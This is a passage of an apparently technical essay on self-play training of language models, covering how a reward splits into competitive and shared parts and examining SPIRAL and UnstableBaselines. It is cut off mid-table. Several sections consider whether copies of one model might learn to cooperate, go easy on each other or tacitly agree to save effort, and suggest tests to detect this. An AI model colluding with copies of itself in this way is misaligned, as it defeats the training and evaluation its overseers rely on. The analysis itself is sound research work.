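# Shared rewards in zero-sum self-play between copies of a language model

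## Self-play, zero-sum rewards and the part both copies share

In self-play, a model plays a game against itself and learns from the results. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in the 1990s, and the Go program AlphaGo relied on self-play two decades later. More recently, researchers have applied the method to large language models. The model plays poker, noughts and crosses or a word game against a copy of itself, and a training program adjusts the model after every batch of games. No human has to write exercises or grade answers, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner.

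Most of these games are zero-sum, which means that the players' rewards add up to zero in every outcome. One copy wins exactly what the other loses, so the two have nothing to gain by cooperating. However, training code often includes more than the rules of the game, and may add a small reward for putting an answer in the right format, keeping it short, or reaching a draw. The rewards then no longer add up to zero, and some outcomes can give both copies more reward than others.

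No published study appears to have directly measured whether rewards of this kind can train two copies of a model to cooperate in a game meant to set them against each other. Researchers do publish the rewards they use, and from those one can calculate how much the two copies stand to gain together. Whether a model learns to collect that gain is still largely conjecture. The calculation needs only a little game theory and one fact about how the training works.

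### One model in two seats

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. In the systems discussed here, one model with a single set of weights plays both sides of a game, and only the prompts differ. One prompt assigns the model the role of player 0 and shows it player 0's cards, and the other does the same for player 1. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) describes its players as models with identical parameters and different prompts. The system in *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known example of the method, works the same way. Below, a "copy" means the model playing one role, with that role's prompt.

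The usual training rule is a policy gradient. The model's policy, written $\pi_\theta$ for weights $\theta$, is its habit of giving certain outputs in certain situations. The model plays a game, the training program notes the reward, and it then changes the weights so that the outputs from that game become more likely in proportion to the reward credited to them. A negative reward makes them less likely. With two seats the rule credits each output with the reward of the seat that produced it:

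$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \in T_0} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\, R_0 + \sum_{t \in T_1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\, R_1\Big]$$

Here $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the turns of player 0 and player 1, $y_t$ is the output at turn $t$ (conditional on what that player sees), $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the two players' rewards for the whole game, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make $y_t$ more likely. The update $g$ is the average over many games. In practice the program first subtracts a role-specific baseline from each reward, which is the average reward of that seat in that game. This reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its expected direction, because subtracting the same amount whatever the player does favours no output over another.

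The two halves of the formula update the same weights, each to increase a different player's reward. In a zero-sum game, these objectives are opposed. Suppose the copies drifted into a habit in which player 1 always folds its hand. Player 0 gains, and training strengthens player 0's half of the habit. Player 1 loses the same amount, and training makes folding less likely. The two rewards average zero whatever the weights are, so there is no surplus that could make the habit worthwhile for player 1. This is also why, as Liao and colleagues remark, mean scores in self-play don't measure progress in such a game.

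The same is true of a game that gives a reward of 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. The rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but the total is the same in every outcome, so neither copy can change it.

### Splitting the reward in two

To see what happens once the rewards stop cancelling, take half their sum and half their difference:

$$C = \frac{R_0 + R_1}{2}, \qquad Z = \frac{R_0 - R_1}{2}$$

Adding and subtracting these gives back the original rewards:

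$$R_0 = Z + C, \qquad R_1 = -Z + C$$

$Z$ is the competitive part of the reward, which adds to one copy's reward the same amount it subtracts from the other's. $C$ is the shared part, or cooperative residue, which both copies receive in full. In a zero-sum game, $C$ is zero in every outcome, while $Z$ is zero if the players always receive the same reward.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that every two-player game can be split in exactly one way into the sum of a zero-sum game and a team game, in which both players receive identical payoffs. In the paper's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose every morning between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place.

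| Vendor 1 at, vendor 2 at | Profits | Competitive part Z | Shared part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| airport, airport | 120, 40 | 40 | 80 |
| airport, beach | 240, 200 | 20 | 220 |
| beach, airport | 600, 80 | 260 | 340 |
| beach, beach | 300, 100 | 100 | 200 |

The shared part is largest when vendor 1 has the beach to itself, but both vendors end up there because vendor 2 earns 100 dollars at the beach and only 80 at the airport. When vendor 2 moves to the beach, the shared part falls by 140 dollars (from 340 to 200), while vendor 2's competitive part rises by 160 (from −260 to −100). The competitive gain is slightly larger than the shared loss, so vendor 2 moves even though the two vendors would earn much more in total if it stayed at the airport.

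In their longer working paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai write that others seem to have been aware of the split before them, but that they know of no earlier published version. It has since become standard. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) proves it for games with any number of players and for both finite and continuous choices. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) calls it "well-known" and uses the same letters, Z and C.

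Only the algebra from Kalai and Kalai carries over to self-play. They wanted a fair way for two parties to divide the proceeds of cooperation, and they assume the parties can sign binding agreements and pay each other. Two copies of a language model playing poker can do neither, so whatever they do with the shared part of the reward has to result from the training rule.

### What the update does with each part

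The following calculation is derived from the definitions above, not taken from the literature. We treat each seat as having its own weights, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, and set the two equal at the end. Player 0's expected reward is $J_0(\theta_0, \theta_1)$ and player 1's is $J_1(\theta_0, \theta_1)$.

The first half of the policy gradient credits player 0's outputs with player 0's reward. On average this amounts to asking how $J_0$ changes when only seat 0's weights move. The second half does the same for $J_1$ and seat 1. The update is therefore

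$$g = \nabla_{\theta_0} J_0 + \nabla_{\theta_1} J_1 \quad \text{at } \theta_0 = \theta_1 = \theta.$$

Now put in the split. With $\bar{Z}$ and $\bar{C}$ for the expected values of the two parts, $J_0 = \bar{Z} + \bar{C}$ and $J_1 = -\bar{Z} + \bar{C}$, so

$$g = \big(\nabla_{\theta_0}\bar{Z} - \nabla_{\theta_1}\bar{Z}\big) + \big(\nabla_{\theta_0}\bar{C} + \nabla_{\theta_1}\bar{C}\big).$$

The second bracket adds up the effect on $\bar{C}$ of moving seat 0's weights and the effect of moving seat 1's. By the chain rule this sum is the full derivative of $\bar{C}(\theta, \theta)$, the change in the expected shared part when both seats change together:

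$$g = \big(\nabla_{\theta_0}\bar{Z} - \nabla_{\theta_1}\bar{Z}\big) + \frac{d}{d\theta}\bar{C}(\theta, \theta).$$

For the shared part of the reward, $C$, the training rule is equivalent to training a team on its average reward. This needs no special design, because the two copies have the same weights and each receives $C$ in full. If $Z$ were zero, the update would contain nothing else, and self-play would be cooperative training.

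But $Z$ is usually not zero, and the first bracket has a minus sign where the other has a plus, because player 0 gains when $Z$ rises and player 1 gains when it falls. The first bracket pushes the weights toward outputs that win for player 0 in seat 0 and for player 1 in seat 1. The update adds this competitive term to the shared one without giving the shared one priority, so a large competitive term can point the other way and outweigh it.

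The average reward of the two copies is $\bar{C}$, so a rule designed to raise that average would contain only the second bracket. The actual rule credits each copy's outputs only for their effect on that copy's own reward, with the other copy held fixed. Because the copies share weights, the resulting update changes both at once.

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018), a paper on training several neural networks against one another, sets up its problem in nearly the same way. It defines a "simultaneous gradient" that collects the derivative of each player's loss with respect to that player's own parameters. In general, this is not the gradient of any single function. The paper's players have separate parameters, so tying them together is an added step here, but the simultaneous gradient before that step is the same. The paper then splits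 the matrix of the simultaneous gradient's derivatives into a symmetric and an antisymmetric half. For simple games with losses $x^{\mathsf T} P y$ and $x^{\mathsf T} Q y$, the symmetric half depends only on $P + Q$ and the antisymmetric half only on $P - Q$, which are $C$ and $Z$ up to a factor of two and a change of sign from losses to rewards. The symmetric half on its own gives ordinary descent on one function, while the antisymmetric half on its own makes the players circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

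The match holds only for simple games. Balduzzi and colleagues give a zero-sum game with no antisymmetric half at all. One player's loss is $x^2 + y^2$ and the other's is its negative, so neither player's choice affects what the other should do. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) also points out that one cannot in general write a game's gradient as the sum of a purely symmetric and a purely antisymmetric game. The split into $Z$ and $C$ holds for any two rewards, because it divides the rewards before anyone takes a derivative, but it tells us less about where the learning ends up.

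Cheung and Tao offer some independent support for treating the two parts as opposing each other within one update. They study multiplicative weights, a learning rule that shifts probability toward choices that have earned high rewards, and ask whether small differences in the starting point grow or shrink. This depends on the sum of a contribution from the competitive part, $Z$, which is always positive, and a contribution from $C$, which is always negative. If the contribution from $Z$ is larger everywhere, nearby starting points move apart, much as they would in a zero-sum game. The result concerns stability rather than cooperation, but here too the two parts add and the outcome depends on which is larger.

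### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game in which the two parts of the reward favor opposite choices. Each player chooses once, either to cooperate or to defect, without first seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives 3, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0.

| Player 0, player 1 | Rewards | Z | C |
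|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 | 3 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Let player 0 cooperate with probability $p$ and player 1 with probability $q$. Averaging over the four outcomes gives

$$J_0 = 1 - p + 4q - pq, \qquad J_1 = 1 - q + 4p - pq,$$

and from these

$$\bar{C} = 1 + \tfrac{3}{2}(p + q) - pq, \qquad \bar{Z} = \tfrac{5}{2}(q - p).$$

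The two copies have the same weights and, in a symmetric game like this one, in effect the same prompt, so $q = p$. The expected shared part is then $1 + 3p - p^2$, which climbs steadily from 1 when both always defect to 3 when both always cooperate. Its slope is $3 - 2p$. This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the shared part always pushes toward cooperation. The competitive term is the slope of $\bar{Z}$ in $p$ minus its slope in $q$, or $-2.5 - 2.5 = -5$. Adding the two:

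$$(3 - 2p) - 5 = -2(1 + p)$$

The net slope is negative everywhere. Start the model at any mixture of cooperating and defecting, and the policy gradient carries it toward defection, and both copies finish with 1 each when they could have had 3. (A real model has no dial marked $p$. If a single weight controls the probability in the usual way, the slope picks up a factor of $p(1-p)$, which slows the movement near the ends and doesn't change its direction. Separate dials for the two seats wouldn't rescue cooperation either: the slope for player 0 would be $-(1 + q)$ and for player 1 $-(1 + p)$.)

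At $p = 1/2$ the average reward is 2.25. When both copies cooperate, each receives 0.75 more than that, and training makes cooperating more likely in both seats. When both defect, each receives 1.25 less, and training makes defecting less likely. But in the half of games where one copy cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator receives 2.25 less than the average and the defector 2.75 more. These differences outweigh those from the other games, so training favors defecting overall. Across all games, outputs that cooperate receive 1.5 on average and outputs that defect receive 3.

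The shared weights don't help here, even though the two copies are the same model and their policies always change together. Someone who reasoned superrationally, choosing as if an identical player will make the same choice, would look only at the slope $3 - 2p$ and cooperate. The policy gradient instead compares games in which random sampling came out differently for the two copies.

Multiplying the competitive part $Z$ by a factor $k$, with the shared part $C$ unchanged, makes the net slope $3 - 2p - 5k$. For $k$ below 0.2, the slope is positive at every $p$, and the copies learn to cooperate. For $k$ above 0.6, it is negative at every $p$, and they learn to defect. Between these values they settle on a mixture, such as $p = 1/2$ when $k = 0.4$. The copies can therefore learn to cooperate while some competition remains, but having a shared part does not guarantee that they will.

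### Separable and coupled terms

So far we have treated $C$ as a single number. In real training code it is a sum of several reward terms, and terms of the same size can have very different effects depending on who controls them.

A bonus of 0.1 for writing the answer between the required tags is a separable term, because each copy earns it through its own output and the opponent cannot affect it. If both copies earn the bonus, $C$ rises by 0.1 and the game is no longer zero-sum, but neither copy gains a reason to help the other. Each learns to write its tags as it would if it were playing alone. If $f_0$ is player 0's bonus and $f_1$ is player 1's, the shared part contains $(f_0 + f_1)/2$ and the competitive part contains $(f_0 - f_1)/2$. Half of the training pressure on the format comes through each part, in the same direction, and together they train each copy to improve its own score.

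Hwang and Rey-Bellet give the general version of this. They call two games strategically equivalent if every player's gain from switching between two choices is the same in both games, whatever the others do. They show that a game in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action is strategically equivalent to both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. Such separable payoffs can be counted as either common-interest or zero-sum without changing any player's incentives, so a large $C$ made up of separable terms is not a sign of cooperation.

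A coupled term is a reward to one copy that the other copy's moves can raise or lower. Only a coupled term can give a copy a reason to help its opponent, because otherwise its moves can't affect the opponent's reward. Suppose the code gives each copy a reward of 1 whenever both name the same one of two words. If each copy names the first word with probability $p$, the expected shared part is $p^2 + (1 - p)^2$, there is no competitive part, and the net slope is $4p - 2$. Unless $p$ starts at exactly one half, training drives both copies to the same word.

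Coupling isn't enough, though, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why. Player 0's expected reward there was $1 - p + 4q - pq$. Apart from the constant it has three pieces: a cost of cooperating that player 0 bears itself, a gift that it receives when player 1 cooperates, and a small term that depends on both choices. The same three pieces appear, with the roles swapped, in player 1's reward. Here is what each contributes to the slope when both copies play $p$:

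| Piece of player 0's reward | Through C | Through Z | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| own cost, −p | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| gift from the other copy, +4q | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| joint term, −pq | −2p | 0 | −2p |
| Total | 3 − 2p | −5 | −2(1 + p) |

The gift is the only reason mutual cooperation is worth more than mutual defection. It is clearly a coupled term, but it has no net effect on training because the competitive part subtracts exactly what the shared part adds. Player 0 benefits from receiving the gift but cannot cause it in a single round, and it gains nothing by giving one.

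Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, split a game into three components and call this one the nonstrategic component. It is the part of each player's payoff that depends only on what the other players do. Changing it leaves every player's incentives, and so the set of equilibria, the same, but changes how good those equilibria are for the players. Candogan and colleagues prove that altering this component alone can make a game's pure equilibria coincide with its efficient outcomes, or make them differ.

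The other two components are a potential part, in which a single function records what each player gains by changing its own move, and a harmonic part, in which the players keep changing moves in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. For two players with equally many choices, the formulas start from half the sum and half the difference of the payoffs, just like $C$ and $Z$, and then apply a correction that removes the nonstrategic part. With this correction, the harmonic part of the prisoner's dilemma above is exactly zero. By this measure the game contains no conflict, and the function that both players climb is $-p - q - pq$, which is highest at mutual defection. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) builds on the same decomposition to score how close a game is to a pure potential game. A high score helps predict whether learning converges, but it does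 not measure cooperation.

In one decomposition, half the sum of the rewards measures what the copies could gain together. In the other, the potential part measures where their separate incentives lead. For the problem of copies that cooperate when they shouldn't, the first quantity shows how much they could gain by cooperating, and the second helps indicate whether training will lead them to do so. The two can favor opposite actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where the first favors cooperation and the second favors defection.

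The points above apply to games with a single simultaneous move. In games with many turns, such as poker, board games and negotiations, a gift can later benefit the giver. If player 0 helps early on, player 1 sees it and may respond, so player 0's later rewards depend on its own earlier help. The policy gradient credits the early output with those later rewards. Help that would be purely a gift in one round can therefore become an incentive over several. This happens only if player 1's policy already returns help at least some of the time, because training can't strengthen a response that never occurs.

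Over many turns, even a reward term that seems clearly separable, such as a format bonus, can also become slightly coupled. In a game played through text, each copy's output becomes part of the other's prompt, so a confusing or malformed message could make the opponent more likely to get its own format wrong. The reward formula alone can't rule this out, so finding out whether it happens in a particular system requires testing.

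### Three questions for every training system

These distinctions suggest what to ask of any self-play system whose authors have published its rewards.

The shared part's influence on training depends on how much $C$ varies, compared with $Z$, across the outcomes the model actually reaches. A bonus that both copies receive in every game has no effect, however large it makes $C$, because training responds to differences in reward between outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, $C$ ranges from 1 to 3 and $Z$ from −2.5 to 2.5. A system that gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a few hundredths for good formatting is much closer to zero-sum than the prisoner's dilemma is.

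Two copies can help each other only if their rewards are coupled, meaning that one copy's moves can raise or lower the other's rewards. If each copy earns its rewards alone, the fact that both do well doesn't show that they helped each other. When rewards are coupled, one has to look at which moves affect the other copy's rewards and whether the copy that makes them gets anything back.

**Does either copy gain by breaking the cooperation?** The test is whether, at the outcome with the highest $C$, one copy can do better by deviating while the other's play stays fixed. If two copies are rewarded for naming the same word, neither gains by naming a different one, so training can hold them at the joint optimum. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a copy earns 3 when both cooperate but could earn 5 by defecting, so the policy gradient will push it to defect. In a longer game, the answer also depends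 on how the other copy would respond and whether enough of the game remains for it to do so.

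## SPIRAL: a reward that is zero-sum on paper

SPIRAL, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2025 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, has a published reward that contains only the result of the game. One model plays both seats in Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn Poker is a tiny form of poker played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each player holds one card, the third stays hidden, and the players check, bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, the players propose trades of tokens such as wood and gold, which are worth different amounts to each of them. At each turn the model writes its reasoning and then an answer, and the program passes only the answer to the game.

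No move earns anything until the game is over. Player 0 then receives a reward $R_0$ of −1, 0 or 1, and player 1 receives $R_1 = -R_0$. Liu and colleagues state no bonus for correct format, no bonus for short answers and no payment for draws. As written, then, the shared part of the reward is zero in every outcome of all three games. The length of a game doesn't matter either, since the discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less, is 1. (A lower discount factor would give a losing player a reason to stall, but it would take exactly as much from the winner as it saved the loser, so the sum would still be zero.)

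In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with four billion parameters, for 400 steps of 128 samples, or 51,200 turns of play. The model's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. The same model reached 39.7% when it was instead trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. These gains drew attention to the paper, but they are weak evidence of how the two copies treat each other.

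### The role-specific baseline

Liu and colleagues don't train directly on the reward. For each game and each role, the program keeps a running average $b$ of past rewards and subtracts it:

$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b$$

The result $A$, called the advantage, replaces the reward in the policy gradient. Every turn a seat took in a game receives the same advantage, so a bad move in a won game gets as much credit as a good one.

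Each seat needs its own average because the seats are unequal. Late in training, the copy in the first seat won 62.4% of games. If we ignore draws, its average reward was about 0.25 and the second seat's was about −0.25. Without a baseline, the first seat's outputs would receive positive credit on average just for coming from the better seat. A single average over both seats wouldn't correct this, because the two rewards in each game sum to zero and so the average is zero.

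There is a small oddity in the published algorithm. It updates the baseline before subtracting it, so the current reward is already part of the average. With $b$ for the old baseline,

$$A = R - (0.95\,b + 0.05\,R) = 0.95\,(R - b).$$

The advantage is therefore 5% smaller than it would be in the usual order. This does not change the direction of training, because the reduction is the same for every game and both seats. It hardly affects the speed either, because Liu and colleagues use the optimiser Adam, which largely adjusts for the overall size of the updates. The old baseline depends only on earlier games, so subtracting it does not favour any output in the current game.

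Suppose a system with this baseline gave both copies an extra shared reward of 0.1 in every game. The baseline would absorb half of that reward after 14 games of a given type and 95% after 59, leaving almost none of it in the advantage. A constant reward has no expected effect on training even without a baseline, so the baseline would only remove the noise that the reward adds.

Now suppose both copies received the 0.1 only when a game ended in a particular way, and that 30% of games did. The baseline would rise by 0.03. Games with the rewarded ending would then have 0.07 more advantage than without the bonus, and all other games 0.03 less, so the gap between them would still be 0.1. On average, the update would push both roles toward the rewarded ending just as strongly as it would with no baseline. Keeping a separate baseline for each role doesn't prevent this when the shared term depends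 on what the copies do, because each baseline averages only that role's past rewards and doesn't include what the other role received in the same game.

The baseline matters a great deal for keeping SPIRAL's training stable. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 3,500 characters to almost none after 200 steps, leaving little more than an empty reasoning block followed by a move. Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150, and its general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%. The size of the gradient dropped to nearly zero after step 200, whereas with the baseline it stayed at around 0.1.

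Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to variance, arguing that noisy updates throw the model back and forth between extreme strategies until it settles on very short answers. That may be right, but their published win rates leave some doubt about whether variance is the whole explanation. With rewards of 1 and −1 that average 0.25, subtracting the average reduces the mean square of the reward only from 1 to about 0.94. At step 128, shortly before the collapse in the run without a baseline, the first seat of the normal run won 48.7% of games, so the baseline would have been close to zero. However, these win rates combine all three games, and a large advantage for the first seat in one game could cancel an advantage for the second seat in another. In that case, the baseline would reduce variance more than the combined figures suggest.

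The collapse also shows that copies in self-play can change together without colluding. Both copies stopped reasoning at about the same time because they are the same model. From outside, this could look like a tacit agreement to save effort, but SPIRAL's reward doesn't penalize effort, so the copies gained nothing by saving it. If the reward had included a bonus for short answers, the same change would have increased both copies' rewards, and its cause would have been much harder to identify.

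### From the formula to the game code

The equation $R_1 = -R_0$ comes from the paper's description of the algorithm. Liu and colleagues run the games with TextArena, a library of text-based games for language models, whose code determines the winner. If the training program computes player 1's reward by changing the sign of player 0's, as the published algorithm does, the two rewards sum to zero whatever the library returns. If it takes both rewards from the library, the sum depends on how the library scores each way a game can end.

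The documentation of the released code leaves both possibilities open. spiral-rl's *SPIRAL-on-Tinker* describes version 0.2.0 of the package, a later release that supports a different training service alongside the original setup. Its example computes each player's advantage from that player's own return, with a separate baseline for each player. The two lines that do this don't make the returns sum to zero. The package also includes its own implementations of TextArena games, so TextArena's standard rules may not apply to all of them.

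TextArena simplified how it stores the state of a game in version 0.6.9, released on 1 July 2025, at about the same time as SPIRAL. Liu and colleagues don't name the version they used, so the documented rules below are evidence about how the library works in general, but they can't settle what happened in the experiments.

**Invalid moves.** TextArena's *Create a Game*, an undated guide for programmers, provides a function for invalid moves whose consequences range from a warning to the loss of the game. The guide gives no reward for either player. The difference matters, as one can see by working out the plausible cases with player 0 at fault:

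| Consequence of player 0's invalid move | Rewards | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| player 0 loses, player 1 wins | −1, 1 | −1 | 0 |
| player 0 loses, player 1 receives nothing | −1, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| warning, and the game continues | none yet | — | — |

A remark in the paper supports the first row. Liu and colleagues also trained the model against fixed opponents, and explain that opponents which sometimes made invalid moves were easier to learn from because the model could then win and receive a reward. So in those runs, an opponent's invalid move counted as a win for the model. If self-play used the same rule and gave the player at fault −1, the two players' rewards still summed to zero after an invalid move.

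This would also explain how the model could learn the correct format without a format bonus. Training failed completely in the experiment with opponents that chose random legal moves. The model could earn a positive reward only if every move it made was valid, and the probability of that falls quickly as the game gets longer. A player whose moves are valid 80% of the time would get through five turns without an invalid move only about a third of the time. In self-play, the opponent makes the same kinds of mistakes, so each copy can win when the other makes an error. The competitive part of the reward is then enough to teach both copies the format.

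Under the second row of the table, by contrast, the average reward per copy could be as low as −0.5 early in training, when many games end with an invalid move. It would rise toward zero as the model learned to make legal moves. Both copies would score better over time, but only because each was learning to avoid its own mistakes.

Even this case contains a small coupled term. A copy that is about to lose receives −1 whether it plays on legally or makes an invalid move, but the other copy gets its reward of 1 only if the losing copy plays on. Playing on is therefore a gift to the other copy. As with the gift in the prisoner's dilemma, the giver gains nothing from it, so training neither strengthens nor weakens the choice.

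**Draws.** The paper's formula gives both copies 0 for a draw, so their rewards still sum to zero. TextArena's guide includes a function for declaring draws when a game reaches a stalemate, runs out of turns or ends by agreement, but doesn't specify their numerical rewards. spiral-rl 0.2.0 has a setting for filtering out draws, which is off by default, and another that allows up to five retries. If the program replaces drawn games with new ones, the model trains only on games with a winner. Each seat's average result in those games is still the negative of the other's, so replacing draws wouldn't add a shared part to the reward. Giving both copies a bonus or penalty for drawing would add one.

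### Trades that benefit both players

A shared part of the reward would be easiest to overlook in Simple Negotiation. Liu and colleagues describe this game in ways that don't sound zero-sum. They write that the players have a "natural incentive to trade" because they value each resource differently, and they say in a blog post about the work that the game requires the model to find "mutually beneficial trades".

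Whether it is one depends on how the program turns the value of the tokens into a reward. Take an invented example in which wood is worth 5 to player 0 and 10 to player 1, while gold is worth 12 to player 0 and 8 to player 1. Player 0 gives one wood for one gold. Player 0 gains 7 and player 1 gains 2, so both own more than before by their own valuations. Two scoring rules treat this trade very differently:

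| Scoring rule | Rewards after the trade | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| each player receives its own gain | 7, 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| the player with the larger gain wins | 1, −1 | 1 | 0 |

If each player receives its own gain, most of the reward from this trade is shared. The shared term is coupled because neither player can trade alone. The cooperation is stable because player 1 would lose 2 by refusing. Training could teach the copies to trade, although they would still compete over the terms of the trade.

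If only the larger gain wins, player 1 should refuse, because the trade leaves it further behind player 0 even though it is better off. Any trade that improves one player's lead worsens the other's by the same amount, so two players who knew each other's valuations would never both have a reason to accept. Trades can still happen when a player doesn't know what the tokens are worth to the other and misjudges who gains more.

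The available evidence suggests that the negotiation game has a winner and a loser. The paper's formula allows only rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and the two players' rewards add up to zero. In the example negotiation game in TextArena's guide, the function that ends the game picks the winner by total resource value. The guide doesn't specify whether the function compares final holdings or the increase since the start, but this doesn't affect the shared part of the reward as long as the winner receives 1 and the loser −1. The guide's example is a general Negotiation Game, while spiral-rl 0.2.0 lists SimpleNegotiation-v2, which may have different rules. The library's function for declaring winners also accepts more than one player, so a programmer could let both sides win, though nothing in the guide suggests that the negotiation game does this.

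The prompt in the guide's example lists a player's tokens and their values to that player, with an instruction to trade to maximise its total resource value. It doesn't mention doing better than the opponent. A model that took this literally would accept the trade above as player 1, and could lose the game as a result. If SPIRAL's prompt was similar, the model may have begun training more willing to trade than the reward justified, and training would then have tended to make it less willing. This is conjecture, but counting the accepted trades at each stage of training would be a simple way to check it.

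### What the game records can show

Liu and colleagues publish statistics from five points in training for the model trained on all three games. The last column gives its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that was not used in the self-play.

| Step | Moves per game | Reasoning tokens per turn | First seat wins | Second seat wins | Wins against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 4,061 | 42.7% | 57.3% | 12.5% |
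| 128 | 7.63 | 1,609 | 48.7% | 51.3% | 28.5% |
| 256 | 8.47 | 1,755 | 53.2% | 46.8% | 51.8% |
| 384 | 9.43 | 1,921 | 59.1% | 40.9% | 66.7% |
| 400 | 9.55 | 2,032 | 62.4% | 37.6% | 67.4% |

The games became more than five times longer. Learning to make legal moves would lengthen games even if nothing else about the model's play changed, and this is a more ordinary explanation than the copies learning to keep a game going together. Nobody can win Tic-Tac-Toe in fewer than five moves, so the early average of 1.69 suggests that many games ended almost at once, probably because of an invalid move. About three quarters of the increase had happened by step 128.

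The later increase, from 7.63 to 9.55 moves, could reflect better play. Players who block each other's threats in Tic-Tac-Toe often fill the board, which takes nine moves. Since the game can't last longer than that, an average of 9.55 means that at least one of the other games averages more than nine moves. Without separate figures for each game, we can't tell how much each contributed to the increase. In any case, SPIRAL's reward gives the copies nothing for prolonging a game.

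The win rates of the two seats add up to 100% in every row. Tic-Tac-Toe ends in a draw whenever both sides play well, so there should be at least some draws by the end of training. Liu and colleagues must have left them out, divided them between the seats or avoided them in some other way, so the table can't show whether draws became more common.

The first player's advantage may have grown because moving first helps in Tic-Tac-Toe and the model learned to use that. The growth need not mean that the second player has learned to let the first one win, a habit that a zero-sum reward gives the second player no reason to keep.

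The amount of reasoning per turn fell by 60% in the first 128 steps and then rose slowly. The paper's caption mentions only an increase, which is accurate from step 128 onward. Training used the role-specific baseline during the fall and had no stated reward for brevity. Later systems do reward short answers, but SPIRAL shows that the output of both copies can become much shorter without such a reward.

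The results against Gemini come closest to testing whether the copies go easy on each other. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. SPIRAL's role prompts specify which player the model is but don't identify its opponent. If the model had learned to let its copy win, it would probably have gone somewhat easy on Gemini too, unless it could recognise its copy from its play. The improvement is therefore modest evidence against such a habit. A direct test would compare the model's choices in the same positions against a copy and against another opponent of similar strength.

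Liu and colleagues don't report a test of this kind. The average score of the two copies couldn't have revealed cooperation either, because it is always zero under a zero-sum reward.

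## UnstableBaselines: format bonuses larger than the result of the game

SPIRAL's published reward contains only the result of the game. UnstableBaselines (2025), a library of training code for TextArena games that shares some authors with SPIRAL, adds a reward for every turn. In the library's early examples, the bonus for one correctly written legal move is larger than the difference between winning and losing. The shared part of the reward is therefore nominally very large, but the two copies can gain little from it by cooperating because of how the library assigns credit.

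The fullest example is in *MindGames (NeurIPS 2025 Competition)* by Guertler and Cheng (2025), who helped write the library. It walks through a complete training script, meant as a starting point for entrants to a contest they helped organise. The script trains Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger relative of the model in SPIRAL, on three games at once. In Colonel Blotto, two commanders each divide 20 units among three fields, and the first to win a majority of nine rounds wins the match. In Codenames, two teams of two compete, and one member of each team gives clues to the words the other must guess. The third game is a three-player prisoner's dilemma repeated over several rounds. Copies of the model play every role in all three games.

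### From the game result to the credit for a turn

The script first takes a player's game result $R$ and subtracts $b$, the running average for that role, as in SPIRAL. It then splits the game into steps, each consisting of what a player saw on one turn, what it wrote and a reward. Each step receives two additions:

$$c_t = (R - b) + f_t + v_t$$

The format bonus $f_t$ is 1.5 if the answer is in the required box, and the validity term $v_t$ is 1.0 for a valid move and −1.0 for an invalid one. Finally, when the program draws a batch for training, it normalizes the rewards within each game environment. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the steps from that game and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

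$$A_t = \frac{c_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If a malformed answer earns no format bonus, the additions for a single turn are:

| Turn | Format | Validity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| well-formed, valid | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| well-formed, invalid | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| malformed, valid | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| malformed, invalid | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A malformed answer can still be a valid move, because the program passes the model's whole text to the game when it finds no boxed answer. The bonuses for the best and worst turns differ by 3.5. If game results run from −1 to 1, a win and a loss differ by 2, so validity alone affects the reward as much as the outcome of the game does. With a role average of zero, a well-formed, valid turn in a lost game has a reward of 1.5 before normalization, compared with 0 for a malformed, invalid turn in a won game.

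UnstableBaselines also used these values outside the competition, in its June 2025 release, to train a smaller model on the two-player board game SimpleTak, and kept them in the July version. Later examples use much smaller values. UnstableBaselines' *Train a reasoning model to play tic tac toe with PPO* suggests 0.1 for correct format, 0.1 for a valid move and −0.1 for an invalid one. The default settings in its *Configuration* contain only penalties, of 0.1 for a malformed answer and 0.1 for an invalid move.

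| Example | Best turn | Worst turn | Gap | Gap as a share of win minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
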